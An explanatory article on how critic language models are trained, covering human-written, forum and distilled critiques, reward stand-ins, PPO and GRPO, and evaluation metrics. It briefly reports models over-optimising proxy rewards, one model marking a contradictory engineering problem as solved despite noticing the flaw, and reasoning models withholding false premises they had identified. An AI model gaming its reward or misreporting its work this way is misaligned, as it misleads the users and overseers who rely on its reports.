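# How language models are trained to write critiques: data, rewards and pipelines

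## What does a critic model do, and what makes a critique good?

A critic model, or critic, is a language model that takes a question and an answer and writes a critique, a text that points out specific flaws in the answer. Developers mainly use critiques to help people judge answers that are hard to check, or give them to the model that wrote the answer (the generator) so that it can write a second attempt (the revision). Many critiques also end in a verdict, which is an overall judgement such as "correct" or "incorrect", or a score. General-purpose language models will write a critique on request, but they miss errors and report errors that are not there, so since at least 2022 several groups have trained models specifically for this task.

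### One bug, three critiques

A two-line Python function serves as the running example. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI trained to review code, and use the function to illustrate how they collected their data. A user asks for a function that makes a list of n lists. The generator's answer is right: it builds a fresh empty list n times. A contractor then edits one line, and the function reads:

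```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

The result looks the same as before when printed. But multiplying a list in Python repeats references to its contents instead of copying them, so the n lists are all the same list, and an item appended to the first shows up in all of them. The contractor planted this flaw and wrote down what it was, so the trainers know what a critic ought to find.

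In the paper's illustration, a good critique points out that the code "creates multiple references to the same list", so editing one will change them all. Another critique, "The function name n_lists is not very descriptive," is a nitpick, perhaps true but trivial. The illustration has no example of an invented flaw, but suppose a third critic claimed that the function crashes when n is zero, although it correctly returns an empty list. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes how critics arrive at such claims on programming problems by stepping through correct code, getting the trace wrong and basing an objection on the wrong result. A reader who does not redo the trace may well find that objection more convincing than a vague complaint.

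One defence is to require evidence for every complaint. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a critique as a claim together with a "witness", such as a counterexample or a failing test, that lets a verifier with a limited budget check the claim. A three-line script that appends to the first list and prints the second would be a witness for the planted bug. Running the function is enough to disprove the claim about n being zero.

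Real critiques often mix all three kinds of comment, and then it is not obvious which of two critiques is better. McAleese and colleagues give the example of one critique that correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, and another that makes two minor quibbles and no false claims. They have people rate the features separately instead of using a single rule to decide. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), which deals with critiques of arguments rather than code, also scores correctness and strength separately. Under its guidelines, adding a significantly wrong claim to a good critique typically lowers the critique's correctness score but not its strength score.

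### Judging, naming and advising

A critic needs three abilities to deal with the faulty function: recognizing that the answer is wrong, which the literature calls discrimination; naming the flaw; and giving advice that leads to a fix. Here, that advice would be to build each inner list separately. The good critique above names the flaw but leaves the fix to the reader. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) say in *CRITICEVAL*, a benchmark for critics, that good feedback both finds the flaws and makes helpful suggestions for correcting them.

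Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, turned these abilities into separate tasks and trained one model on all of them. The model judged whether an answer had flaws, wrote critiques, judged whether a given critique was valid and helpful, and wrote revisions. The split has a practical use. When asked for a critique, their model had to produce one even for a perfect answer, and then a nitpick or an invention is all it can offer; the separate yes-or-no judgement makes it possible not to ask. (Being able to judge did not guarantee being able to explain, a gap they measured.)

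A reward model also judges answers, but it outputs only a number. It might give the faulty function 0.2 and the original 0.9, which is enough to rank them but doesn't show how to fix the faulty one. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* that such models compress complex criteria into simplified numerical signals. The distinction between reward models and critics has become less clear, because "generative reward models" write a critique of two answers before stating which is better. These count as critics to the extent that someone cares about the text and not just the final preference.

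A critic's verdict turns out to be a poor guide to the quality of its critique. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people assess critiques from *CriticBench* (2024), a benchmark that scores a critic by its verdicts. The verdict was right in 81.3% of cases, but about a third of those (26.0 percentage points) came with a low-quality critique. In this sample, people rated critiques with a wrong verdict as high quality more often (78%, or 14.6 of 18.7 percentage points) than critiques with a right one (68%).

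Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found the first half of this pattern in generative reward models but not the second. The rate of correct preferences with flawed critiques was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained for the task. In one example, the model prefers the better of two answers on the causes of the French Revolution because of its structure and calls both factually correct, while the human critic had marked the other answer down for historical errors. With only two options, a model can pick the right one for a bad reason or for none. Wrong preferences almost always came with bad critiques. The results may differ from those of Tang and colleagues because Wang and colleagues tested pairs of answers rather than single solutions, or because of how they judged critiques.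 They had a model compare each critique with a human one, so a sound point that the human did not make can count as a flaw, which would also raise the rates of flawed critiques somewhat.

### How researchers measure critiques

McAleese and colleagues ask contractors to rate each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions. Comprehensiveness measures how fully the critique covers the clear and severe problems. Critique-bug inclusion measures whether it points out one particular bug that the researchers specified beforehand. Contractors also rate, separately, whether the critique contains at least one nitpick and whether it contains at least one "fake problem", the form's name for an invented flaw. The resulting rates are shares of critiques with at least one such comment, so a critique with five invented flaws counts the same as one with a single invented flaw.

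The running example shows how inclusion differs from comprehensiveness. A second function in the paper's illustration, `reverse_list`, returns `input_list[:-1:]`, which in Python drops the last element without reversing the list. Whether or not this was intended, a critique that mentions only the shared inner list would include the known bug but would not be comprehensive.

Precision and recall express the same tension as fractions. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, break a critique into its smallest self-contained claims. Precision is the share of those claims that are factual. Recall is the share of claims in a reference critique that the critique under test also makes or implies. The F1 score combines the two:

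F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a critique of the example makes three claims, about the shared list, the undescriptive name and the imaginary crash. If the complaint about the name counts as true, precision is 2/3. If the reference critique lists the two real bugs, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 4/7, or about 0.57. The nitpick raises precision from 1/2 to 2/3, so this measure doesn't discourage true but trivial complaints. The score also depends on the reference. Sun and colleagues used references written by GPT-4, which averaged 7.0 claims, while the human critiques in their data averaged 3.3. A short, accurate human critique will therefore tend to have low recall.

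Verdicts are scored on whole answers, and verdict accuracy is the share of answers the critic judges correctly. A critic can score well on it without finding any errors. If nine answers in ten are right, a critic that always writes "correct" scores 90%. CriticBench therefore computes precision over the answers the critic calls wrong and recall over the answers that are wrong, and this critic's recall is zero. Papers use "precision" and "recall" for both claim-level and answer-level scores, which are not comparable.

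The last two measures are the share of answers that revision after a critique turns from wrong to right, and the share that it turns from right to wrong. Xie and colleagues report both on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. Their generator, Qwen2.5-Coder, solved 7.88% at the first attempt. When the same model, without any critic training, criticised and revised its own solutions, 2.30% went from wrong to right and 1.82% from right to wrong, so the final score was 7.88 + 2.30 − 1.82 = 8.36%. (The paper describes these as fractions of the initially wrong and initially right solutions, but the sums only work if they are shares of all solutions.) Revision therefore broke nearly a quarter of the solutions that had been right (1.82 out of 7.88). The final score reflects only the net gain of about half a point, so on its own it gives little information about a critic.

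### The training methods in outline

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example outputs. Trainers collect questions, answers and critiques, then adjust the model to make each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of the example critiques more probable. The examples can come from people, as in Saunders and colleagues' work, or from a stronger model. Lan and colleagues list several critics, including Auto-J, that developers fine-tuned on critiques from GPT-4. This method teaches a model what critiques look like but gives it no feedback on the critiques it would write itself.

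In reinforcement learning, the critic writes critiques, each receives a reward, and training makes the high-reward ones more probable. Where no program can compute the reward, trainers often use a reward model that scores critiques rather than answers. People compare or rate sample outputs, and the reward model learns to predict their preferences. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe in three steps: train a model to follow requests, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the first model against the reward model. He calls the resulting reward "at best a proxy objective" and warns that the model can over-optimise it, gaining reward without getting better.

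Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is an algorithm for that last step. It updates the model in small increments and limits how much one batch of samples can change it. To measure whether a critique did better than expected, PPO also trains a value function that predicts the reward, usually a second network about as large as the model. Textbooks such as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) call this value-estimating component the "critic", but it writes no critiques and is unrelated to the critic models discussed here.

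Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the value network. The model writes a group of outputs for the same input, and each output's score depends on how it compares with the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Say a critic writes four critiques of the faulty function, and only the first leads to a working revision. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25, and the advantages are about 1.73 for the first critique and −0.58 for each of the others. If all four succeed or all four fail, the rewards are identical and the critic has no difference to learn from. Xie and colleagues chose GRPO because PPO's value network gave noisy estimates of critique quality in their experiments.

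Both methods usually include a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty grows as the model in training drifts from a reference model, usually the fine-tuned version it started from. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, added it at every token to mitigate over-optimisation of the reward model. The penalty limits how far the critic can exploit a flawed reward, but it doesn't correct the reward itself.

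### No answer key

Many different critiques of the same answer can be good. A good critique of the faulty function could explain the shared reference, show a failing test or suggest the fix, and it could stop there or go on to `reverse_list`. Tang and colleagues describe critique as an open-ended task with no single ground truth, so a critique can't be checked against a known answer the way a maths solution can. People do have a fair idea of what makes a critique bad. In *CriticEval*, annotators sorted the failures of model-written critiques into 12 modes, and missed errors and inaccurate claims usually went with the lowest scores. But checking a new critique for these two failures requires knowing which flaws the answer really has, which is what the critic was meant to find out.

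Every pipeline therefore rewards a stand-in for quality that trainers can collect or compute. One option is to have another model judge. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) compares three versions of this approach. In the first, the judge scores the critique alone on six criteria, including whether it is specific, faithful and comprehensive. In the second, the judge doesn't see the critique and scores the revision as better than the first answer (1), about equal (0.5) or worse (0). In the third, the judge sees everything and scores the critique and revision together. The same critique could score well under one version and badly under another. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses maths problems with known answers, so the critic's verdict on whether an answer is right can be checked, and training begins by rewarding correct verdicts.

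| Stand-in | What training favours | Example | How it can part from quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human example | Critiques that resemble those people wrote | Saunders and colleagues | The critic picks up the writers' omissions |
| Stronger model | Critiques that resemble a stronger model's | Auto-J, trained on GPT-4's critiques | The stronger model's mistakes come along |
| Human rating | Critiques that a reward model expects people to rate highly | McAleese and colleagues | Raters may like a critique that they cannot check |
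| Revision | Critiques after which the generator's new answer passes | Xie and colleagues | The generator may succeed without the critique's help, or fail despite it |
| Checkable verdict | Verdicts that match the known truth | Xi and colleagues, first stage | A right verdict can rest on an invented flaw |
| Judge | Critiques that another model scores highly | *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* | The critic can exploit whatever the judge overlooks |

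Few pipelines fit in a single row of the table. Xi and colleagues add a revision reward in their second stage and keep the verdict reward alongside it. McAleese and colleagues rely on human ratings, but the planted flaws mean that raters know at least one flaw a critique should find, even without a complete list. Their contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, but agreed significantly more when they had a description of a planted bug.

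## How are critics trained on critiques written by people?

Work on trained critics largely goes back to Saunders and colleagues, who in 2022 fine-tuned language models at OpenAI on critiques written by contractors. The critiques were of topic-based summaries, each covering one aspect of a text. Contractors also wrote over 6,000 of these summaries, along with the questions they answer, for more than 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia entries and web articles. Evaluating a summary is not hard for people. It takes about ten minutes, according to OpenAI's short account of the project, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022). That made human critiques feasible to collect but left little room for a trained critic to help.

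### From one summary to five tasks

One record in the paper contains a question about the setting of a short story. The story is about a quiet king who does all the work himself, and it ends with thanks to "king Steve. Minecraft Steve." The answer describes a medieval kingdom. The record labels this answer as flawed and includes the critique "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." After the critique come a label marking it as helpful and a revised answer that places the kingdom in Minecraft.

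The record contains an example of each of the model's five tasks, from writing the summary to revising it. Saunders and colleagues used a single model for all of them so that the critic would have access to whatever the generator had learned about its own mistakes. In a training example for critiques, the passage, question and answer come first, followed by a line asking whether there are any critiques and, if so, to write one. The model learns to continue with "Yes" or "No" and, after "Yes", with the critique. It learns only from the words that a contractor supplied and not from the passage or the answer. This format also produces a score:

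flaw score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

The score estimates how likely a contractor is to find a flaw. The researchers fill in the "Yes" themselves to get a critique of any answer.

The researchers wanted critiques of model-written answers, so they collected the data in rounds. They first trained a model on the human summaries alone. Contractors then criticised and revised that model's summaries, and in a third round they judged critiques from a model trained on the earlier data. The final training set for summaries had 15,277 critiques and 41,724 judgements of critiques, and older question-answering and summarization tasks added another 19,194 critiques. Contractors had to limit each critique to one problem, avoid general complaints and start with the most serious flaw. The researchers treated an answer as flawless if the contractor wrote no critique of it.

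### Do the critiques help people find flaws?

To test the critic, Saunders and colleagues asked contractors to find as many flaws as they could in summaries of longer passages. Some worked alone, and others saw eight model-written critiques, which they could adopt with a click, edit or ignore. The summaries came from the model, from contractors working honestly, and from the same contractors trying to hide a flaw.

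Contractors with assistance found about 50% more flaws. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the model's summaries, against 54% without help, and rated those summaries 4.9 out of 7 on average, against 5.6 without help. The misleading summaries provide a check on whether people were just accepting whatever the critic suggested, because the writers of those summaries had recorded the hidden flaw. Other contractors found it 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with assistance. The writers also judged the contractors' critiques and considered 73% valid without assistance and 71% with it, so the additional critiques were about as sound as the rest. However, the biggest increase was in minor flaws, and most of the model's critiques were about omissions. In an earlier experiment, contractors had to choose the better of two answers. Human-written critiques improved their accuracy, but the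 effect of model-written ones was too small to distinguish from noise.

Saunders and colleagues repeated some measurements with five models of increasing capability. The better models' summaries were harder to criticise. Contractors found nothing to criticise in over 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with fewer than 15% of the weakest models'. The better models still wrote helpful critiques of their own summaries more often, though even the best model's critiques fell well short of those written by people. Results on artificial tasks were less consistent, and the researchers did not claim that the trend was fundamental.

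Revision worked only in the larger models. Revisions written with a critique were better than those written without one only if the model generated several critiques and used the one it scored as most helpful. Writing several revisions without a critique and keeping the best appeared to work even better.

### The generator-discriminator-critique gap

The paper also asks whether a model that can tell that an answer is bad can say what is wrong with it. To compare the two abilities on one scale, Saunders and colleagues used each to choose between answers:

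- G is the average quality of a single answer from the generator.
- D is the quality of the better of two answers according to the model's flaw score.
- C is the quality of the answer chosen through critiques. The model writes one critique of each answer, a person rates the severity of any valid flaw it names, and the answer with the less severe flaw wins.

D − C is then the gap between discrimination and critique. Suppose one summary of the king's story mentions Minecraft and another doesn't. The flaw score may correctly rank the first as better. But if the critique of the second only criticises its wording, the person has no strong reason to reject it, and C falls below D.

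One measure of quality is how often the chosen answer beats a single sample. Even a perfect judge choosing between two answers scores only 75%, because half the time the sample is the chosen answer itself, and that tie counts as half a win.

On summaries, D was higher than C, and the gap stayed about the same as models became more capable. The gap was also positive for a logic puzzle in which the model must find values that satisfy a formula, but negative for addition and multiple-choice reading comprehension. It can be negative because a person, or a program in the artificial tasks, checks every critique, so the model can guess at a flaw and have the guess confirmed. The flaw score doesn't have this advantage, which makes the positive gap on summaries more striking. Showing people eight critiques per answer instead of one improved C, but it still seemed to fall short of D.

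Saunders and colleagues conclude that models may have relevant knowledge that they do not put into critiques, but this may not explain the whole gap. They point out that a discriminator might recognise a contractor's writing style and predict flaws because that person's answers tend to have them, without detecting any particular flaw. OpenAI describes the problems behind the gap as ones the models "can't or don't articulate", and the experiment can't separate the two. The difference matters for training because a model that can't name a flaw needs to learn more about the subject, whereas a better reward might be enough for one that can but doesn't.

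### Evidence from newer models

Newer reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so researchers can check whether the reasoning mentions a flaw that the answer omits. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) describes a yarn problem that contradicts itself about how much yarn Maria used. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning pointed out the contradiction and settled on one reading, but its answer didn't mention the contradiction. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini behaved similarly. *RPCBench* (2026) tested seven reasoning models on requests for recommendations. In 6,625 of 31,172 responses (21%), the reasoning identified a false premise that the final answer left out, even though the model could articulate it. These results may not carry over to critics, because the flaws were in questions rather than answers.

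A model can also describe a flaw and still mark the problem as solved. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) tests models on problems with contradictory data. In one, a gauge reading implies that a beam rests on its support, but the calculation shows that its end lifts off. GPT-6 Astra reported that it could not solve the problem. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote that the reading was inconsistent with the model of the beam, but still returned a solution marked as solved. Anyone who checked only the status would wrongly conclude that it had missed the flaw.

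*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted errors into models' reasoning. The models could recover and give a correct final answer without mentioning the error, and a linear boundary separated their internal activations in these runs from those in error-free runs. This is fairly direct evidence of an internal error signal that doesn't appear in the written reasoning. But the models hardly ever recovered from their own errors. The highest recovery rate was 1.9%, for an 8-billion-parameter model on school maths. Tests with inserted errors may therefore overstate how well models notice flaws in ordinary use.

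*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* measures a different gap, between answering questions and judging critiques. With GPT-5.4 as the reference, eight models answered between 16% and 99% of the questions correctly, but their verdicts on critiques agreed with the reference 88–96% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest at answering, agreed 95.3% of the time. These are raw agreement rates, so a model could score well partly because one verdict was much more common than the other. None of these experiments repeats the comparison of C with D, and it is unclear whether newer models have narrowed that gap.

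### Forums, paid annotators and code reviews

Hiring people to write thousands of critiques is slow, but critics can also learn from corrections that people have already posted online. In *Shepherd*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter critic at Meta partly on data from Stack Exchange and 16 question-and-answer communities on Reddit. They treated a post as the question, a top-level comment as the answer and a reply to that comment as the critique.

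Most replies are not critiques, so the researchers kept those that contained phrases such as "wrong" or "beg to differ", or after which the writer edited the answer. To check accuracy, they required a critique of a supposedly wrong answer to have more votes than the answer. They also removed profanity and links, and kept one critique per post. The keywords favour people who announce their disagreement. One reply kept in the paper begins "You are obviously wrong" and ends by wishing for the death of Internet Explorer. A reply to the faulty function in the running example saying that it "creates multiple references to the same list" contains none of the keywords, so it would be kept only if the writer then edited the answer.

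The researchers added 1,317 critiques from expert annotators, at a quoted price of $8 per example. The annotators saw a correct answer next to the one they were criticising, which made errors easier to spot. In human comparisons, Shepherd's critiques won 49.6% of the time against ChatGPT's and 59.7% against those of SelFee. SelFee has the same base model as Shepherd and over 20 times as much training data, all from ChatGPT. Shepherd received more top scores than ChatGPT but also gave more wrong verdicts. In one example, the answer says that some frogs also eat fruit, vegetables and nectar. Shepherd calls this inaccurate and proposes a stronger claim, that whole species live mainly on plants.

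Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, relied entirely on paid annotators. NVIDIA recruited over 7,000 of them, prohibited them from using language models, and had three to five people write feedback on each answer. The team kept feedback from the three whose overall judgements agreed most, because an inspection of early data suggested that outliers tend to be mistaken, and dropped the example if even these three differed too much. That left feedback on 81,642 answers. Outliers probably are often mistaken, but when a flaw is hard to see, the outlier may be the only person who found it. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), which covers creative writing, three people assess each pair of texts. A language model then merges their points, removes vague ones and resolves conflicts, so the model's output determines what finally counts as human criticism.

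HelpSteer3 trained one model to write feedback and another to revise answers. Together, the two models raised Llama 3.3 70B's score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 62.4 to 74.8. A stronger starting model rose only from 85.0 to 87.0, which is within the margin of error. Much of the feedback described an answer without criticising it, and the researchers estimated that only about two-thirds of the feedback gave the revising model something to act on. The researchers got more useful criticism by generating extra feedback and favouring feedback with words such as "however" and "lack".

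Code reviews are another large source, because developers routinely comment on each other's changes before accepting them. Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments*, inspected 383 random examples from a widely used training set and found 184 of them (48%) unsuitable. In 98 cases the comment asked for no change, often because it was only a question, and in 25 the comment was unclear. The remaining 61 relied on information outside the code that the model would see. These are especially harmful for a critic, because it learns to make complaints without evidence, and such complaints look like invented flaws to a reader.

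Researchers have tried several ways of cleaning this material:

- *Distilling Desired Comments for Enhanced Code Review with Large Language Models* (2024) looks for comments that led to a later fix, much like Shepherd's edit rule. The fix shows that the developer acted on the comment, which is good but imperfect evidence that the comment was right.
- Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui (2026), in *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness*, had Llama 3.1 70B score 176,613 comments for relevance, clarity and conciseness. Their first pipeline removes irrelevant comments and rewrites the rest. This made the comments too uniform, so the second rewrites only the poor ones. Neither checks whether a comment is correct, and a clear, polite and false one can pass.
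- Centellas-Claros and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini to identify unsuitable examples. The first did somewhat better than chance and the second often rejected nearly everything. Both models are old, so current ones may do better.

*Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews* (2025), the paper behind the first rewriting pipeline, reports that models trained on the rewritten comments produce more accurate comments. In the later study, Ben Sghaier and colleagues score generated comments with BLEU. BLEU measures word overlap with a reference comment, so a higher score is weak evidence that a critic finds more real flaws.

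### What human examples leave out

People miss flaws, so the training data omits them too. In the OpenAI experiment, contractors working alone missed 73% of the flaws that others had hidden, even though they were told to take enough time to be thorough. The usual rate is probably lower, because those flaws were deliberately subtle and the passages were long. When a contractor misses a flaw, the critic gets no example of how to name it. If the contractor found no other flaws, the answer also enters the data as flawless, and the model learns to output "No" for similar answers. Shepherd reduced this problem by showing annotators a correct answer, which is possible only where one exists. Planting flaws also reduces it.

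Saunders and colleagues expect that a critic trained only by imitation will rarely write a critique that no contractor would have written. It can still be more thorough than an individual contractor. With help from a critic trained on their own group's work, the assisted contractors found flaws they would otherwise have missed. This is probably because different people overlook different things, and because the model tries eight times to critique each answer. However, the critic has few examples from which to learn about errors that almost everyone overlooks.

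The answers in the data may also differ from the ones the critic will see. Forum critiques and code reviews address answers and code written by people. HelpSteer3 used models that were popular when annotation began, including some with only 2 billion parameters, and their mistakes are often easier to find than those of a newer generator. Collecting critiques in rounds, as OpenAI did, keeps the answers current but requires more human work each time the generator improves. A mismatch isn't always harmful, however. For example, OpenAI's critic was trained on passages of up to 2,048 tokens, and the researchers noticed no decline on longer ones.

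Cost limits the use of critiques written by people, especially in subjects that need experts. Shepherd's 1,317 expert critiques come to about $10,500 at the quoted price, and they mostly cover everyday reasoning and school maths. Expert critiques are still cheaper than full answers written by experts. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) makes this case with 3,853 critiques from 411 finance professionals, though it used them to improve answers and grading criteria, not to train a critic. Many developers have instead asked a stronger model for critiques, which is cheaper than asking people.

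## Can a critic learn from a stronger model's critiques?

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the output of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. This can cost much less than collecting critiques from people. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) spent about $0.29 in model fees on each of the 32,100 examples in MultiCritique, the dataset they built for *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, compared with $8 for each of Shepherd's expert critiques.

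Most pipelines follow the same four steps:

1. Collect answers of mixed quality, usually from several models, so that the student sees good work as well as a range of mistakes.
2. Ask the teacher to criticise each answer. Some developers also show it a reference answer, which is one they know or believe to be right.
3. Remove critiques that fail some check, for example because the verdict contradicts a known answer.
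4. Fine-tune the student to write the remaining critiques. It usually sees only the question and the answer, even if the teacher had a reference.

### What a filter can catch

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, had GPT-4o critique 50,000 answers to questions from educational websites. They describe no filter, so the critiques give an idea of a teacher's raw output. They checked 50 by hand and found inaccuracies in roughly 20%, including missed errors and objections to correct steps.

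One record asks for the roots of 43x²/5 + 5x + 28/5, which are (−25 ± i√4191)/86. The answer has −5 in place of −25. It also puts 4ac, a term in the quadratic formula, at 238 instead of 192.64. GPT-4o approved all of this. The paper prints a corrected analysis below GPT-4o's critique, but the correction is wrong too:

| | GPT-4o's critique | The paper's corrected analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Repeats the steps, including 4ac = 238, and approves them | Objects to the last simplification but accepts 4ac = 238 |
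| Verdict on the answer | Correct | Incorrect |
| Roots | (−5 ± i√4191)/86 | (−25 ± 5i√213)/86 |
| After a filter on verdicts | Removed | Kept |
| After a filter on corrected answers | Removed | Removed |

The corrected analysis names a real flaw: the answer multiplied the denominator by 5 but not the −5 in the numerator. A filter that checks only the verdict would keep the analysis whatever flaw it named, even an invented one. Requiring the correct roots would remove the analysis because of its bad arithmetic, even though its objection is sound.

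Both filters need an answer key. The paper presents another record, about mitosis (the ordinary form of cell division), as an example of a good critique. In it, GPT-4o marks the answer wrong for saying that mitosis helps produce eggs and sperm. The critique is mistaken because the question is about eukaryotes in general, and plants make their eggs and sperm by mitosis, although most animals make them by meiosis. Checking against a final answer can't catch this kind of mistake.

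### GPT-4 and the first open critics

Early open critics mostly learned from GPT-4 alone. The dataset behind UltraCM has about 257,000 critiques. Auto-J's has only 4,400, but they cover 58 kinds of task. Prometheus learned from critiques of 100,000 answers, and it needs a scoring criterion and a reference answer in its input. GPT-4 also wrote the 100,000 answers, basing them on its own reference answers, so they resemble the references more closely than real answers would. CritiqueLLM (2024), another critic for open-ended tasks, is from the same period.

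Lan and colleagues argue that a student trained on one model's critiques picks up that model's flaws, and they built MultiCritique to reduce the problem. They collected 10,700 requests from 123 kinds of task and had eleven models answer them. For most tasks, a reward model selected one low-, one medium- and one high-scoring answer to each request. GPT-4 wrote a description of the task, a list of criteria and a reference answer. The researchers left out the reference answer for maths and coding, where it made the critiques too similar.

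Four models then criticised each answer separately: GPT-4, Claude Instant, Qwen1.5-72B and InternLM2-20B. Each critique is a list of units, and each unit locates one flaw, describes it, rates its severity and suggests a change. GPT-4 read all four lists and sorted every unit into one of seven categories. A sound unit gets no penalty points, a wrong description of a flaw gets 4, and an objection to a flawless passage gets 5. GPT-4 then merged the sound units into a single critique and repaired or dropped the others. GPT-4 was therefore judging its own critiques along with the other models', and it is poorly placed to notice its own blind spots.

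A poor critique can remain in the finished data, as one record shows. The user sets up a role-play with "You are a viking conquering enemy lands. Your name is", and the answer introduces Bjorn Ironside and his ambitions. The final critique lists as a moderate flaw that Bjorn shows no respect for his adversaries and no diplomatic skill. The user asked for neither, so this is at best a nitpick, and the student learns to write others like it.

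The student was a 7-billion-parameter version of InternLM2. On CriticEval, where GPT-4 rates critiques from 1 to 10, fine-tuning raised the student's rating from 3.73 to 5.71. Its F1 score for verdicts on CriticBench rose from 24.7% to 75.2%. Much of the CriticBench gain reflects the student's weak starting point, since Llama 3 8B scored 70.7% without any critique training. Gains from more data levelled off after about 12,000 examples.

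For the reinforcement-learning stage, the researchers paired critiques of the same answer whose penalty totals differed by more than 5 points. Four small models then revised the answer eight times with each critique. A pair stayed in the data only if the supposedly better critique led to better revisions on average, which left 19,700 pairs. The researchers trained a reward model on these pairs and used PPO to optimise the critic against it. The CriticEval rating rose from 5.71 to 6.07, a relative gain of 6.3% that the paper calls absolute, and F1 on CriticBench rose to 75.7%. Without the revision check, reinforcement learning lowered the CriticEval rating to 4.84, apparently because GPT-4's penalty points were too unreliable to serve as a reward on their own.

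In a separate comparison, adding other teachers' critiques to GPT-4's raised the student's rating only slightly. A student trained on the combined critiques was rated 5.17, against 5.07 for one trained on GPT-4's critiques alone. Even a student of InternLM2-20B, the weakest teacher, was rated 4.84. The combined critiques had a clearer advantage in maths and coding, where 20.9% of revisions passed, compared with 18.4% for GPT-4's critiques.

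### Checking the teacher against human labels

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCritic*, used an openly available teacher, Qwen2.5-72B, and checked its critiques more strictly. They took maths solutions from PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked each step as right or wrong, and asked the teacher to criticise one step at a time. Its first critiques tended to repeat the step's own reasoning and calculation, so they often missed the error. So they asked for a second critique, which either tested the step in a different way or looked for faults in the first critique. They kept a solution only if the second verdict matched the human label on every step. The teacher then merged the two critiques into one, which gave the student examples of a critic revising its own judgement.

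In the data that passed the filter, the first critique missed 565 of 4,100 wrong steps (14%) and rejected 738 of 23,706 correct ones (3%). The teacher's real error rates were probably higher, because the filter removed every solution on which the second critique was also wrong.

Training on about 4,500 critiques raised Qwen2.5-7B's F1 score from 34.1% to 54.1%, averaged over six test sets. F1 combines accuracy at locating the first error in wrong solutions with accuracy at accepting right ones, so a critic can't score well by finding fault with every solution.

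### Learning without a stronger teacher

A model can also learn from its own critiques if something other than the model determines which ones to keep. Sherburn, Saunders and Gray tried this in 2022 with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) in *Bootstrapping models to critique chain-of-thought rationales for n-digit arithmetic problems*. In their example, the working for 65 + 62 wrongly carries a 1 from 5 + 2 = 7 and arrives at 137. The critique changes that carry to 0, and redoing the remaining steps gives 127. Because 127 is the right answer, they add the critique to the training data.

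Three examples in the prompt were enough to start the process. On one-digit problems, the process needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer demonstrations than ordinary fine-tuning. But each worked solution contained exactly one error, so the task never required the critic to distinguish correct solutions from flawed ones.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, extended the idea to Qwen2.5-72B with a method called SCRIT. When they asked this model to criticise maths solutions directly, it often approved wrong ones. So they showed it a correct solution to the same problem before it wrote each critique, but left that solution out of the training input. Each critique ended in a corrected solution, and the model itself judged whether the correction was sound. Of 665,000 critiques, 342,000 passed this check, and 170,000 went into training, balanced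 between critiques of right and wrong solutions.

The trained model corrected 50.0% of deliberately wrong solutions, up from 39.7%. On the model's own solutions, accuracy after critique and correction rose much less, from 61.7% to 62.9%. F1 for locating errors rose from 37.8% to 45.0%. Two more rounds with the improved model as its own teacher brought further gains.

The ablations suggest that most of the improvement in locating errors came from the reference solutions, since training on critiques written without a reference raised F1 only to 38.7%. The model's check of its own corrections also helped. In a smaller run with 10,000 examples, F1 was 40.2% with the check and 37.2% without it, slightly below the untrained model's score. The check removes a typical kind of bad critique that a filter on verdicts would keep, in which the model approves every step and then declares the last one wrong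 because the final answer differs from the reference.

Training on critiques of planted flaws worked worst. When the model inserted the errors itself and then learned from critiques of them, accuracy after correction, averaged over three test settings, fell from 53.0% to 49.0%. These errors were simple and repetitive, such as a confused variable or a basic arithmetic slip, whereas OpenAI's contractors could plant errors that were hard to spot.

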